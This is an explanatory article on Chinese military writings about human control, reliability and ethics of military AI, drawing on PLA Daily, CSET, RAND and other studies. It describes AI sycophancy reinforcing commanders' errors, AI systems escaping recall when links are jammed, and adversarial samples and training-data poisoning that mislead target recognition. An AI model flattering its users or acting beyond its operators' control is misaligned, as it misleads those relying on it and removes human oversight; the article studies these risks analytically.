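# Chinese military writings on human control, reliability and ethics in military AI

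## Who writes about military AI in China, and what their writings can show

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, has put artificial intelligence at the centre of its modernization. Officers, military academics and engineers in the arms industry often write about the subject in newspapers, journals and technical papers. Most are hopeful about what AI will do for the PLA. Many also argue that a human commander must keep the final decision, that current systems are not reliable enough for battle, or that ethical rules should bind those who build and use them. Foreign researchers read these texts because China discloses little else about its military AI, but they disagree about how much they can conclude from them.

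### Intelligentization and human control

PLA planners divide modernization into overlapping stages. Mechanization supplied engines, armour and firepower. Informatization linked the machines in networks, so that a missile crew could act on what a distant sensor had picked up. Intelligentization is the stage built on AI. Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, notes that Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in his speech to the 2017 Party congress. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, quote the phrase “accelerate the development of military intelligentization” from Xi’s report. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, states that the congress did not mention the concept, but this looks like a mistake.

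Pollpeter and Kerrigan distinguish “intelligent warfare”, the use of AI in fighting, from the broader “military intelligentization”, which covers anything the armed forces might do with AI. They found no agreed definition of intelligent warfare among PLA researchers, and most of the authors they read did not define it. Bresnick thinks the vagueness is deliberate. Two Chinese authors can therefore both endorse intelligentization but have quite different machines in mind.

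The argument over human control centres on three degrees of it, which can be illustrated by a missile-defence battery guarding an airfield. The battery's radar picks up an incoming missile, and software works out where the missile will land and which interceptor could hit it. With a human in the loop, the battery fires only after an officer approves the shot. With a human on the loop, the battery fires by itself while an officer watches the screen and can call off the engagement. With a human out of the loop, the crew switches the battery on and takes no further part. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond, so an officer who must approve the shot may be too late. Looser control saves time, but it also removes the person who might have noticed that the radar track was really an airliner.

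PLA authors use this same vocabulary in the army's official newspaper, according to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026). They also write a great deal about decision-support systems, which process information and propose options to a commander, who decides. Such a system might advise where to place the batteries. The commander formally keeps control, but how much control they have in practice depends largely on whether they examine the options or just accept the first one.

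### The institutions behind the texts

The Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs, commands the PLA. It has had seven seats since 2017. Lim reports that by August 2026 purges had emptied all but two of them, those held by Xi and by Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector.

Before the reforms that began in 2015, four powerful general departments ran much of the PLA's business under the Central Military Commission. Saunders, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Appendix: Central Military Commission Reforms*, describe how Xi's reforms abolished them and, in January 2016, put 15 departments, commissions and offices directly under the commission. One of the 15 is the Science and Technology Commission, whose job is to drive military science and technology innovation. It had belonged to the General Armament Department, most of whose work passed to a new Equipment Development Department.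 The Science and Technology Commission became a standalone body but kept its role of advising the leadership on weapons development and bringing the armed forces together with the defence industry. The similarly named Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in 2023, is a different organization. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute, describes it as part of Xi's tightening control over the country's science and technology system.

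The newspaper PLA Daily, which many foreign studies rely on, also belongs to the Central Military Commission, but the Political Work Department supervises it. That department, another of the 15 organs, handles political education, Party organization and propaganda. State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026) records no independent board or outside regulator that could overrule the military's political authorities. Although the newspaper and the Science and Technology Commission both answer to the Central Military Commission, an article in the paper is not a statement by the Science and Technology Commission. If an author complains in PLA Daily that AI is unreliable, the complaint shows what the paper's editors were willing to print, but it is not direct evidence of which research the Science and Technology Commission favours.

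Many of the writers work at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's highest research institute for military theory. Its staff wrote over a quarter of the 52 press articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied. Bresnick writes that the reforms directed the Academy to combine emerging technologies with new ideas about how to fight. Others work at the National University of Defense Technology, which trains military engineers and does its own technical research, or at the institutes of the state arms industry, whose engineers design the sensors, weapons and software.

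Bresnick's sample gives a rough idea of who writes about military AI in China. Of the 59 journal articles he studied most closely, 20 were by PLA personnel or staff of PLA academies, 16 by people in the defence industry, and 12 by academics at universities outside the PLA. The rest came from a ministry, companies without clear defence links, or authors who gave no affiliation.

### What each kind of text can prove

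Official statements carry the most authority but usually give the least detail. In The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*, Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University treats Party documents and leaders' speeches as useful evidence of priorities and timetables. They are poor evidence of anything more specific. For example, the Party wants "world-class forces" by the middle of the century, which might mean having the best equipment, being able to beat the United States in a regional war, or being able to operate around the world. Wuthnow doubts that outsiders can tell which meaning is intended, or even whether senior officials know.

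China's public doctrine probably contains no rule on who may let an autonomous weapon fire. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, reviews the textbooks that foreign analysts rely on and finds most of them old. He considers the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* the best. The standard textbook on campaigns dates from 2006 and does not cover AI. The Central Military Commission issued trial guidelines on joint operations in 2020 but has not released the full text.

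PLA Daily is therefore a more important source than a newspaper normally would be. Takagi reports that its theory pages typically run four articles every Tuesday and Thursday, and he read about 370 of them for 2023 alone. According to a translator's note to *PLA Daily translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a column on intelligentized warfare had passed 70 instalments by April 2023.

These signed articles carry less authority than editorials, which state the institution's position. Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* recounts that the paper ran an editorial accusing two top generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, on the day in January 2026 when the authorities announced an investigation of them. A colonel's essay on algorithms has only passed editorial review, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that such essays may not represent official policy. The essays also take different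 positions. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports a PLA Daily commentary that used the US-Israeli campaign against Iran to urge faster adoption of AI. A single article is therefore weak evidence of official policy, and a position that many authors repeat for years is stronger evidence.

Specialist journals have less official standing and more room for argument. Morris ranks two Academy of Military Science journals, *China Military Science* and *Military Art*, highest. It also matters who the author is and whether he writes for an institution or as an individual. In *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (War on the Rocks, 2015), Peter Mattis contrasts a textbook that 35 Academy researchers produced for their institution with the work of two colonels writing as individuals. Foreign readers have often confused these two kinds of authority. Still, unofficial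 debate can become doctrine. An article in War on the Rocks describes how a single line about informatization in the 2002 defence white paper set off a long argument among military writers, which became the basis of the PLA's theory of informatized war. The present debate about AI may develop into doctrine in the same way.

Technical papers have the least authority. They can show that a team worked on a problem and what results it reported, but not that the PLA has fielded the system. More generally, Mattis writes in *Observations on PLA Studies* that writers in PLA publications often fail to separate the capabilities the military has from those it would like to have. Morris complains that only mathematicians and engineers can follow many of the technical papers.

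For questions about reliability, though, this ranking is nearly reversed. An engineer's account of how a target-recognition program fails on poor images is better evidence about the technology than a speech by Xi.

### The translators and analysts

Most of this material exists only in Chinese. For decades, the US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated foreign articles and broadcasts into English. Morris writes that in 2013 the CIA ended the subscription service that supplied its translations to universities and libraries, and that a handful of institutes now do much of the translation.

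Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Bresnick wrote his study, collects Chinese journal articles in bulk and analyses them. RAND and CNA, the research organization that published Pollpeter and Kerrigan, use original Chinese sources in their work for US government clients. The China Maritime Studies Institute (CMSI) at the US Naval War College translates whole articles, including two on what military AI can and cannot do (CMSI 2024). The Air University's China Aerospace Studies Institute also analyses and translates PLA writings. Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, searches many years of PLA Daily for recurring phrases, while Takagi, a colonel in Japan's ground forces, reads the newspaper's theory articles one by one. Morris says the American institutes now keep more of their work from the public.

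### The problem of inference

Bresnick acknowledges that all of these texts are filtered in some way before foreigners see them. Authors outside the PLA seldom have access to secret programmes. Those inside may not know about the latest work, or may not be allowed to discuss it. Some authors leave out what could get them into trouble, and the state can remove whole publications, which skews the sample. For these reasons, Bresnick makes no claim about how much influence the authors he studies have.

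Access to Chinese military writing has been narrowing. In February 2025 China's internet regulator issued rules against spreading undisclosed military information online, including details of weapons tests, exercises and the capabilities of units. Morris sees early signs of a chilling effect. *China Military Science* appears to have closed to the public, and foreign readers lost access to the air force and navy newspapers several years ago. Analysts rely on PLA Daily partly because it is still available.

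Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick reads recommendations as indirect criticism. If an engineer writes that China should develop better battlefield sensors, Bresnick takes this as evidence that specialists consider the current ones inadequate. This rule is sensible and probably unavoidable, but a reader who applies it to every recommendation will find more weakness than the authors meant to admit, because engineers everywhere call for more research, often with the next grant in mind.

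Lim argues that PLA Daily can show what the PLA has repeatedly approved and not retracted as its enthusiasm for AI grew. It cannot show what any officer privately believes, because nothing appears in the newspaper without authorization. When its writers keep stating that a human commander must decide, Lim calls this evidence “not of institutional sincerity but of institutional commitment”. An army that has taught its officers for years that commanders decide would need a new justification to reverse that position, but it may still be building systems that make those decisions without them.

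Lim treats silence the same way. No author in his collection connects the purges with the quality of the data that military AI depends on, though the purges give frightened officers a reason to send false reports to their superiors. Perhaps nobody in the PLA has seen the connection, or perhaps nobody is allowed to publish it. Lim accepts that open sources cannot show which explanation is right, but his argument requires only that nobody is allowed to publish it.

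CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a study of 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020, notes that critics can dismiss official statements as "cheap talk", meaning words that have no consequences for the speaker whether or not they are true. The study instead uses articles by officers, engineers and academics close to the work. Bresnick adds that these people write for other Chinese defence specialists, and he thinks it unlikely that they would deliberately misdescribe a technology to such readers.

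This is a good answer to the suspicion that Chinese doubts about AI are staged for Washington. It does much less to address the other worries, because an author can be honest with colleagues and still be out of date, mistaken or careful about his job. It also makes PLA Daily more credible, because the newspaper's readers are mainly serving personnel. State Media Monitor notes that military rules call for subscriptions down to squad level, so the newspaper is an unlikely place for a message meant only for foreigners. However, its own report for 2025 lists support for China's diplomatic struggles among its tasks.

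Neither Lim's argument nor CSET's can show what the PLA has built. In his Asan Forum essay, Wuthnow advises comparing what Chinese leaders say with what China builds and does. He gives the example of Xi's 2015 pledge not to militarize the Spratly Islands, which satellite pictures quickly disproved. Military AI is harder to check this way because a satellite can't photograph the software setting that makes a drone wait for its operator's approval. Purchasing records help somewhat. Lim cites a 2026 analysis of thousands of procurement requests, by Bresnick and two co-authors, which found that the PLA was prototyping AI for targeting, cyber operations and decision support. But NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders lack the reliable information needed to measure how much of this has reached the troops.

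## Why PLA writers say a human commander must decide

PLA writers give several reasons for keeping a human commander in charge of AI, and they vary in strength. Some would hold no matter how capable the machines became, others rest on faults that engineers may fix, and one is a worry about the commanders themselves. The reasons also support different amounts of control, so two officers who agree that "the commander decides" may still disagree about whether he must approve each shot.

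### Responsibility for war

According to Lim, writers in PLA Daily argue mainly from responsibility. They say a commander can bear the risks of war and answer for the result, while an algorithm can do neither. A PLA Daily article from New Year's Eve 2024 adds that AI cannot reflect on its own actions. The Malaysian newspaper The Star covered the article in *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*.

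If a missile sinks a neutral ferry, a military court can try the officer who ordered the launch, and the prospect of that trial may have made him check the target first. The threat of punishment cannot deter a program. This argument therefore does not depend on how accurate AI is, which is its great advantage over the other arguments for human control.

The argument from responsibility proves less than PLA writers want it to. An officer who lays a minefield is responsible for it even if he is far away when a ship hits a mine. In the same way, an officer could be responsible for a swarm of drones that he launched and then left alone. Responsibility strictly requires only that a named officer gave the order. For it to restrain anyone, the officer also needs time to examine the target and some information that did not come from the machine. An officer with four seconds to approve a shot he cannot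 check takes the blame for the result but has little control over it.

In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as intelligent as a human. Both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They raise the moral question of whether people can leave life and death to machines that have no stake in either, but acknowledge that an AGI that may not fire weapons deters the enemy much less. They don't settle who should have the authority to fire, but conclude that AI must stay under human control, partly because people may misuse it on impulse and partly because it picks up bias from the humans who train it.

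### Judgement and the black box

The New Year's Eve article also argued that AI lacks creativity because it works within boundaries set by its algorithms, while a commander can adapt to events and exploit an enemy's weakness. Its writer preferred an arrangement in which "humans plan and AI executes".

This argument is a weak basis for a permanent rule because it depends on what machines could do at the time. PLA Daily's contributors did not agree on it. Three weeks later, Rong and Hu wrote in the same newspaper that large language models, given classic works to analyse, had produced views of their own that were "not without originality". They wondered whether AGI might one day surpass humans altogether. They defended human judgement on the grounds that war is practical as well as theoretical, and that AGI cannot grasp the practical side.

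Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan offer a better version of this argument in a December 2026 PLA Daily article, which China Military Online posted as *保持积极态度和理性认识，在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能*. The title urges officers to embrace intelligent technology and keep control of it. Sun and Li grant that machines can do things correctly, but think people must still choose the correct thing to do. A program may find the fastest way to destroy a bridge, but it may have no data on whether the army will want to drive across that bridge next week.

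Sun and Li trace the commander's judgement to experience and intuition as well as responsibility, but this is awkward for the PLA because nearly all of its serving officers have formed their intuitions in exercises. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) notes that the PLA has not fought a major conflict since its war with Vietnam in 1979.

PLA writers also cite the "black box" problem. A modern AI system reaches its answers through a huge number of calculations that even its designers cannot easily follow, so it can be wrong without showing any sign of it. The New Year's Eve writer wanted commanders to make final decisions as a safeguard against such errors. PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), an article on uncertainty in command, argues that AI has made the battlefield look more transparent but has hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain of command instead of removing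 it.

A commander can catch a black-box system's errors when he has information the system lacks. For example, if software labels a vehicle a missile launcher but a patrol has just reported a fuel truck on the same road, he can stop the strike. Without that report, he has only the label and a confidence score, so his approval adds little protection against error. The black-box argument therefore supports giving commanders independent sources of information and time to use them.

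### Dependence and AI sycophancy

Sun and Li worry that commanders will come to rely on algorithms without noticing, and that some will hand over life-and-death decisions. If a system has given good advice fifty times in a row and checking it takes ten minutes, a commander with other things to do probably won't check the fifty-first time. Unlike the claim about creativity, this argument gets stronger as AI improves, because people have fewer reasons to stay alert when a system seldom fails. But requiring the commander to decide does not solve the problem, since he can comply by approving whatever the system recommends.

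In June 2026, a PLA Daily writer warned of a related danger, AI sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. He called it a "severe threat" to military operations and blamed training methods and human feedback, Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

In rough outline, developers have a language model write two answers to the same question and ask a person which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model to predict how much people will like a given answer, then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. The scores measure approval rather than truth. People mostly prefer correct answers, but they also tend to like answers that agree with them. When their choices reward agreement, the second model learns to score agreeable answers highly,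 which trains the first model to produce more of them.

Suppose a commander expects the enemy to land on the northern beach and asks the system to confirm that the north is the most likely site. A sycophantic model collects the evidence for the north and plays down the evidence for the south. The commander then mistakes an answer that largely repeats his own view for an independent second opinion. The PLA Daily writer feared such "information cocoons", in which AI approves choices that commanders have already made and ignores the alternatives.

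The risk that a sycophantic model will reinforce a commander's mistake is a poor argument for human command as such, because the mistake starts with the commander and keeping him in the loop does not remove it. Addressing the risk requires some way to make the system argue against its user. Human officers have also long told generals what they want to hear, so a sycophantic model is worse than a staff only if the staff speaks frankly.

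### How much control the commander keeps

PLA writers have never agreed that a human must approve every action. Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter (2022), in *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, describe a PLA Daily article whose author expected technology to push armies towards human-on-the-loop command of autonomous weapons, with human-in-the-loop control as an intermediate stage. They also summarize an article by a researcher at the PLA's Naval Research Academy, who defended the human role in unmanned operations by arguing that people develop the technology, plan the operation and take part in its execution. That argument leaves people an important role even when nobody approves individual shots.

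Sun and Li explain most clearly what a commander should do at each point. Their advice is general, but an invented operation can illustrate it. Suppose a commander has orders to knock out the air-defence radars on an island before a landing.

The commander begins with a live map, fed by satellites and drones, that shows six radars. Sun and Li warn that such a map tempts a commander to think he has a God's-eye view, when the enemy may have planted deepfakes, polluted the data or deceived the algorithms. They recommend checking reports against each other and using cluster analysis, which groups similar data so that patterns and oddities stand out. Five of the radars also turn up in intercepted signals. The sixth appears only in photographs and has never transmitted, so the commander treats it as a possible decoy and sends a drone to look closer.

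Next, the planning software proposes an order of attack within minutes. Sun and Li call the human the last and most crucial "gate" at this stage. The landing force will need the harbour, so the commander strikes out an attack on a radar beside the harbour's fuel tanks and approves the rest. If the system later issues an order that conflicts with the design of the operation, such as one sending drones to the harbour after all, Sun and Li want a human to step in immediately and take back the authority to decide.

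Once the attack is under way, the network lets the commander talk directly to the crew controlling a single drone. Sun and Li ask him to interfere less at this stage, because a general who steers one drone loses sight of the whole operation.

Finally, the drones search, strike and regroup on their own. Sun and Li accept this because it shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it. They object to unlimited delegation because units that pursue destruction for its own sake may break the rules of engagement or cross a political red line. The commander therefore keeps the power to intervene in the main actions and at set thresholds. In this operation, the drones may attack the approved radars without further approval. When one radar truck drives into a village, it crosses a threshold, and the commander must decide whether to attack it.

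The commander is thus in the loop when he approves the plan and on the loop once the drones are flying, which is close to what the PLA Daily author predicted in 2022. Sun and Li do not explain who sets the thresholds or how strict they should be. Their trigger for taking back authority is also weak because it requires someone to notice that an order conflicts with the plan, and a commander who has come to depend on the system is the person least likely to do so.

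### How often PLA Daily repeats the claim

Lim has measured how often PLA Daily prints the principle. He used Chinese keywords to pick out about 57,000 articles that dealt with AI, command or Party control from the more than 145,000 he took from the newspaper for January 2018 to June 2026. He then searched their full text for word combinations, such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop", that placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human. Neither a human reader nor an automated classifier sorted the articles.

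| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

Most of the rise reflects growing coverage of AI. If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, PLA Daily would have printed about 117 such articles in 2025, so growing coverage accounts for about 72 of the 108 extra articles and greater emphasis for the other 36. The change in emphasis may be even smaller, because Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, and articles making the claim increased only a little faster.

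The figures support Lim's more modest point that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the principle. They are less useful for judging how strict a form of control the writers have in mind, because a keyword search could count an author who mentions human-in-the-loop control only to call it a temporary stage. Lim accepts that his method tracks how often certain framings appear and cannot replace a close reading of each article.

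### The AI commander in the laboratory

PLA researchers have nevertheless given an AI supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. Chen described the system in 2024 in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*. A team under the senior engineer Jia Chenxing created this "virtual commander" at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. It imitates a human commander's experience, habits of thought and personality, including the flaws.

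The researchers confined it to the laboratory. Chen explains this by the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which only the Central Military Commission may mobilize the PLA. He adds that drones and robotic dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire, while humans keep command at headquarters. This doesn't fit well with the moral argument about life and death. If machines may kill at the front but may not give orders at headquarters, the restriction protects political authority more than the people the drones may fire on.

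The war games show only that an AI can play the commander in a simulation. Systems that advise real commanders have since moved closer to use. In March 2026, according to the news site CW Pakistan, a team led by Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology published a paper on a tool that combines language models with live battlefield data to show commanders tactical gaps. The team had built the tool into a command platform that can support a battalion. In August, Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) described software that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources. A human formally remains in command in both cases.

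### Does the leadership want AI to make up for weak officers?

The main argument against accepting PLA Daily's claims is based on what the PLA is trying to buy. For the CSET study *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, used a model to translate them, and then manually reviewed a large subset on command, intelligence and targeting.

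Many of these requests concern decision-support systems. The PLA asked for software to predict the course of international events, to help operational commanders plan a response, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that they were experiments. The study doesn't cover classified purchases and cannot show which projects worked or entered service.

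Probasco and colleagues connect this demand to distrust of PLA officers, but with varying confidence. In their summary, they state as fact that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Later in the study, they write only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in the systems for this reason. In *China's AI Arsenal*, published in Foreign Affairs in March 2026, the same three researchers write that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, and that the PLA "may be tempted" to use AI as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". The caution is sensible, because a request for software shows what the PLA wants the software to do but is much weaker evidence of what it thinks of its officers.

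Meia Nouwens, writing for NBR, raises the possibility that leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass officers whose loyalty, rather than skill, they doubt. Bresnick writes in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralized decision-making may prevent it from using such systems well.

Lim replies that PLA Daily contains almost no support for the substitution theory. Its writers have described AI as an assistant since the early years of the AI boom, so they did not adopt the principle recently as a hedge. They also defend it in professional terms, and references to commanders and battlefields outnumber references to Party control by well over 20 to one.

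His reply depends on the January 2026 purge of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Zhang was a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu ran its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Outsiders don't know why they were purged, though some analysts think they had clashed with Xi over the pace of modernization. The purges also reached people who design weapons. *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) reports that three members with defence backgrounds disappeared from the public roster of the Chinese Academy of Engineering in mid-March.

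Lim argues that losing the commanders Xi has removed would matter much less if the PLA accepted AI as a substitute for experienced officers. But the PLA's own newspaper calls such officers irreplaceable, and PLA writers say the systems on which Xi is spending heavily cannot take over an officer's authority. Lim concludes that if AI is replacing commanders, the leadership is imposing this on an army that publicly rejects it. He doubts it will succeed, partly because of that rejection and partly because frightened officers will give the systems false reports.

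Lim and the CSET researchers disagree less than they seem to, because AI can make up for weak officers in two ways. It can take over the decision, which PLA Daily's writers plainly reject, or it can supply the analysis and the plan to a mediocre officer who then signs the order. Nothing in PLA Daily rules out the second, and its writers regularly recommend AI assistance. The second also looks likelier, since it requires no change in doctrine and the PLA is already asking for the software. Sun and Li's warning applies most strongly here, because an officer who doubts his own judgement has the most reason to accept the machine's. Lim also notes that officers who write that officers are indispensable may be defending their profession against both algorithms and politicians.

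Not every senior officer shares the view published in PLA Daily. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in *China Military Science* that he wanted algorithms to draw up the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Bloomberg reported on his article in August 2026, and InternetUA relayed that report in *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026). Zhu may have meant small, fast choices, such as which interceptor to assign to which missile, and he also wrote of the PLA working together with machines. But he would give AI the planning, which the New Year's Eve writer had reserved for humans, as well as the execution. In the same issue, researchers from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology recommended stronger joint decision-making by humans and machines, with algorithms helping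 commanders develop their plans.

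## Why PLA writers doubt that military AI is reliable

Human control is partly a precaution against machine faults, which Chinese specialists have described in some detail. Bresnick's 2024 study for CSET, covering papers from 2020 to 2022, is the fullest English-language account of their complaints.

### How Bresnick chose his papers

Bresnick searched CNKI, a Chinese academic database, for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned AI or machine learning together with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, or AI together with the word "weapon". After reading every title and abstract, he kept 130 papers on military AI and read them in full. He focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or fielding military AI, and recorded each author's worries and recommendations. PLA personnel and defence-industry staff wrote most of the 59, and more than three-quarters appeared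 in journals run by the PLA, the arms industry or another part of the government.

These search terms probably skewed the sample toward worried writers, because a paper on AI and nuclear deterrence is likely to be about risk. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 papers from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, found that caution was rare and that the writers overwhelmingly urged China to move fast. Two exceptions, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that AI might bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The writers Bresnick studied also want the PLA to build these systems, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

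### What can go wrong

Bresnick groups many of the complaints by the qualities of trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is explainable, controllable, reliable, robust and predictable enough for soldiers to depend on.

Explainability is the most common concern in his summary, which cites 13 papers on it, five each on reliability and predictability, two each on controllability and robustness, and one on bias. An officer who can't see why a program recommends something may reject good advice or follow bad advice. Two of the papers concern nuclear forces, where either mistake could be catastrophic. If early-warning software reports a missile launch, the officer on duty has minutes to decide whether it detected a rocket plume or sunlight on a cloud, and a black-box system gives him only its conclusion.

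Controllability is the ability to stop or redirect a system. Some authors fear that people may not be able to control AI completely, and that losing control would escalate a conflict. Suppose two governments agree to a ceasefire while a drone swarm is still hunting for targets. If jamming blocks the recall order, the swarm may restart the war. Many of the authors Bresnick reviews worry about jamming, and some of them recommend giving drones more autonomy so that they can keep operating without a link to their operators, but this would also leave officers with no way to call them back.

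A system may also obey every order and still be unpredictable. Its commander can't safely send infantry forward beside it, because he doesn't know what it will do in a new situation. These writers expect poor predictability to cause accidents, and one of them thinks unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely.

Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions change or an enemy interferes. Some PLA writers worry about adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make a program err. An image classifier, for example, gives each possible label a score. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate which tiny changes to a picture raise the score of a wrong label, and make thousands of them at once. A person would still recognize a missile launcher in the altered picture, but the classifier labels it a bus. In battle, the enemy would have to paint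 such a pattern on the launcher itself, which is harder because the pattern must work from many angles and in different light. Other PLA writers warn that an enemy could instead corrupt the training data, and that the PLA might not know that anyone had entered its networks.

PLA writers also complain of bias, especially in image recognition. If nearly all the warships in a training set are American destroyers, the program may misclassify a Japanese frigate. The writers Bresnick cites fear that such errors will cause false alarms in a crisis.

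Some of these complaints rest on few papers. Bresnick cites only Zeng Zilin on adversarial samples and poor generalization, and Zeng was writing about how the US Army uses AI. One of Bresnick's reviewers also suggested that a Chinese author who warned of cyberattacks escalating into war might just be repeating American writing. The faults are real whoever noticed them first, since neural networks fail in much the same way in any army. But American warnings repeated in Chinese papers are weak evidence that the PLA has run into these problems itself.

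Some complaints are also out of date. Several authors wrote that AI could not reason or understand abstract concepts, which was fair in 2020 but is no longer true of the best language models. The complaints about data and testing are much less outdated.

### From a peacetime exercise to a wrong target

The PLA writers Bresnick cites describe separate problems with data, training and testing, but one can lead to the next. Suppose a PLA team builds a program that picks out enemy warships in drone images.

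The team has no pictures from real battles because the PLA has not fought a war recently. The writers Bresnick cites complain that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. According to a paper from the Dalian Naval Academy, the military also keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Even wartime pictures would be hard to label, since the enemy uses decoys and nobody may know for certain what a missile hit. The team therefore trains the program on pictures from exercises in which Chinese ships play the enemy. These ships sail in close formation, in fair weather, with few civilian vessels nearby.

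A program might be trained to recognize warships from peacetime pictures in which warships sail in formation and merchant ships sail alone. It may learn to rely on formation rather than hull shape, since both distinguish the warships equally well in those pictures. In wartime, when merchant ships sail in convoy for protection, the program would then label them warships. This is an example of poor generalization, in which a program does well on cases like its training data and badly on others.

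The PLA writers Bresnick cites also mention crowded waters, which cause errors even without this mistake. Suppose the program recognizes 95% of warships and mistakes 2% of civilian ships for warships. In an exercise with 10 warships and 50 civilian ships, it would raise nine or ten correct alerts and about one false one. In a strait with 10 warships and 1,000 civilian ships, it would raise as many correct alerts but about 20 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alerts would be wrong even though its error rates had not changed.

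Testing and evaluation, the trials that establish whether a system works before the PLA fields it, should catch this problem, but the program will pass easily if the team tests it on more pictures from the same exercises. Lim reports that PLA Daily calls this "high score, low ability".

Wider trials would help, but Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang, whom Bresnick cites, argue that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario. If ten conditions matter, such as light, sea state and jamming, and each has five levels, there are nearly 9.8 million combinations. Testing them all at 100 trials a day would take more than 260 years. Testing a sample gives a fair idea of average performance, but an enemy will look for the combinations in which the program does worst.

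### The proposed remedies

To cope with scarce data, the authors recommend methods that learn from small samples. Transfer learning starts with a model trained on a related problem, such as recognizing commercial ships, and adjusts it with the few military pictures available. Bayesian program learning describes an object as a set of parts and the relations between them, so a handful of examples may be enough to learn a new one. Other authors suggest adding human expertise through knowledge graphs, which are networks of machine-readable facts, such as which radar a certain class of frigate carries.

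Simulations can also supply training data, including data on storms and convoys that never occurred in an exercise. But their designers have to guess how the enemy will behave, and a model trained on those guesses will reproduce any mistakes in them. Some of the writers Bresnick cites also complain that simulations are slow and expensive.

Many authors want common standards for data, algorithms, networks and tests. One paper says that developers of unmanned naval equipment work in "scattered and chaotic conditions", which makes it hard to connect one system to another. Common standards would also let one unit train its models on another unit's data. Another proposal is for standard test sets, which one paper recommends for AI-enabled missiles. These would let the PLA compare rival designs, though a contractor who knows the test set can tune a missile to pass it.

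The best proposal is to test each part and then the whole system, so that a drone passes trials alone before it is tested in a swarm. If a sensor, a data link, a program and a weapon each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all four will work together only about 81% of the time. Trials of the whole system can also reveal faults that no single part has, such as a data link delivering a target's position after the target has moved.

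### What lasted and what changed after 2022

For their RAND report *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. Most of the research they found is meant to speed up the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

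The researchers in this newer sample still lacked realistic data, above all for underwater operations and complex air combat, and they recommended much the same remedies as before: more collection, common measurement standards, synthetic data and small-sample methods. Takagi found the same worry in PLA Daily's 2023 theory articles, whose writers pointed out that intercepted signals and reconnaissance pictures arrive without labels, that the enemy mixes false information with true, and that methods that work in self-driving cars may therefore fail in war. The repeated complaints suggest that nobody had found an easy solution, but they don't prove that the PLA made no progress, because engineers always want more data.

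Language models raised new concerns. In 2023, some writers cited by Takagi warned that ChatGPT predicts likely words and would answer at random on military questions outside its training data. Wang and colleagues report that by 2025 many PLA researchers were worried about hallucinations, the false statements that such models produce fluently. Scholars also feared that AI would make errors no human would make, and that officers might miss these errors because they could not imagine them.

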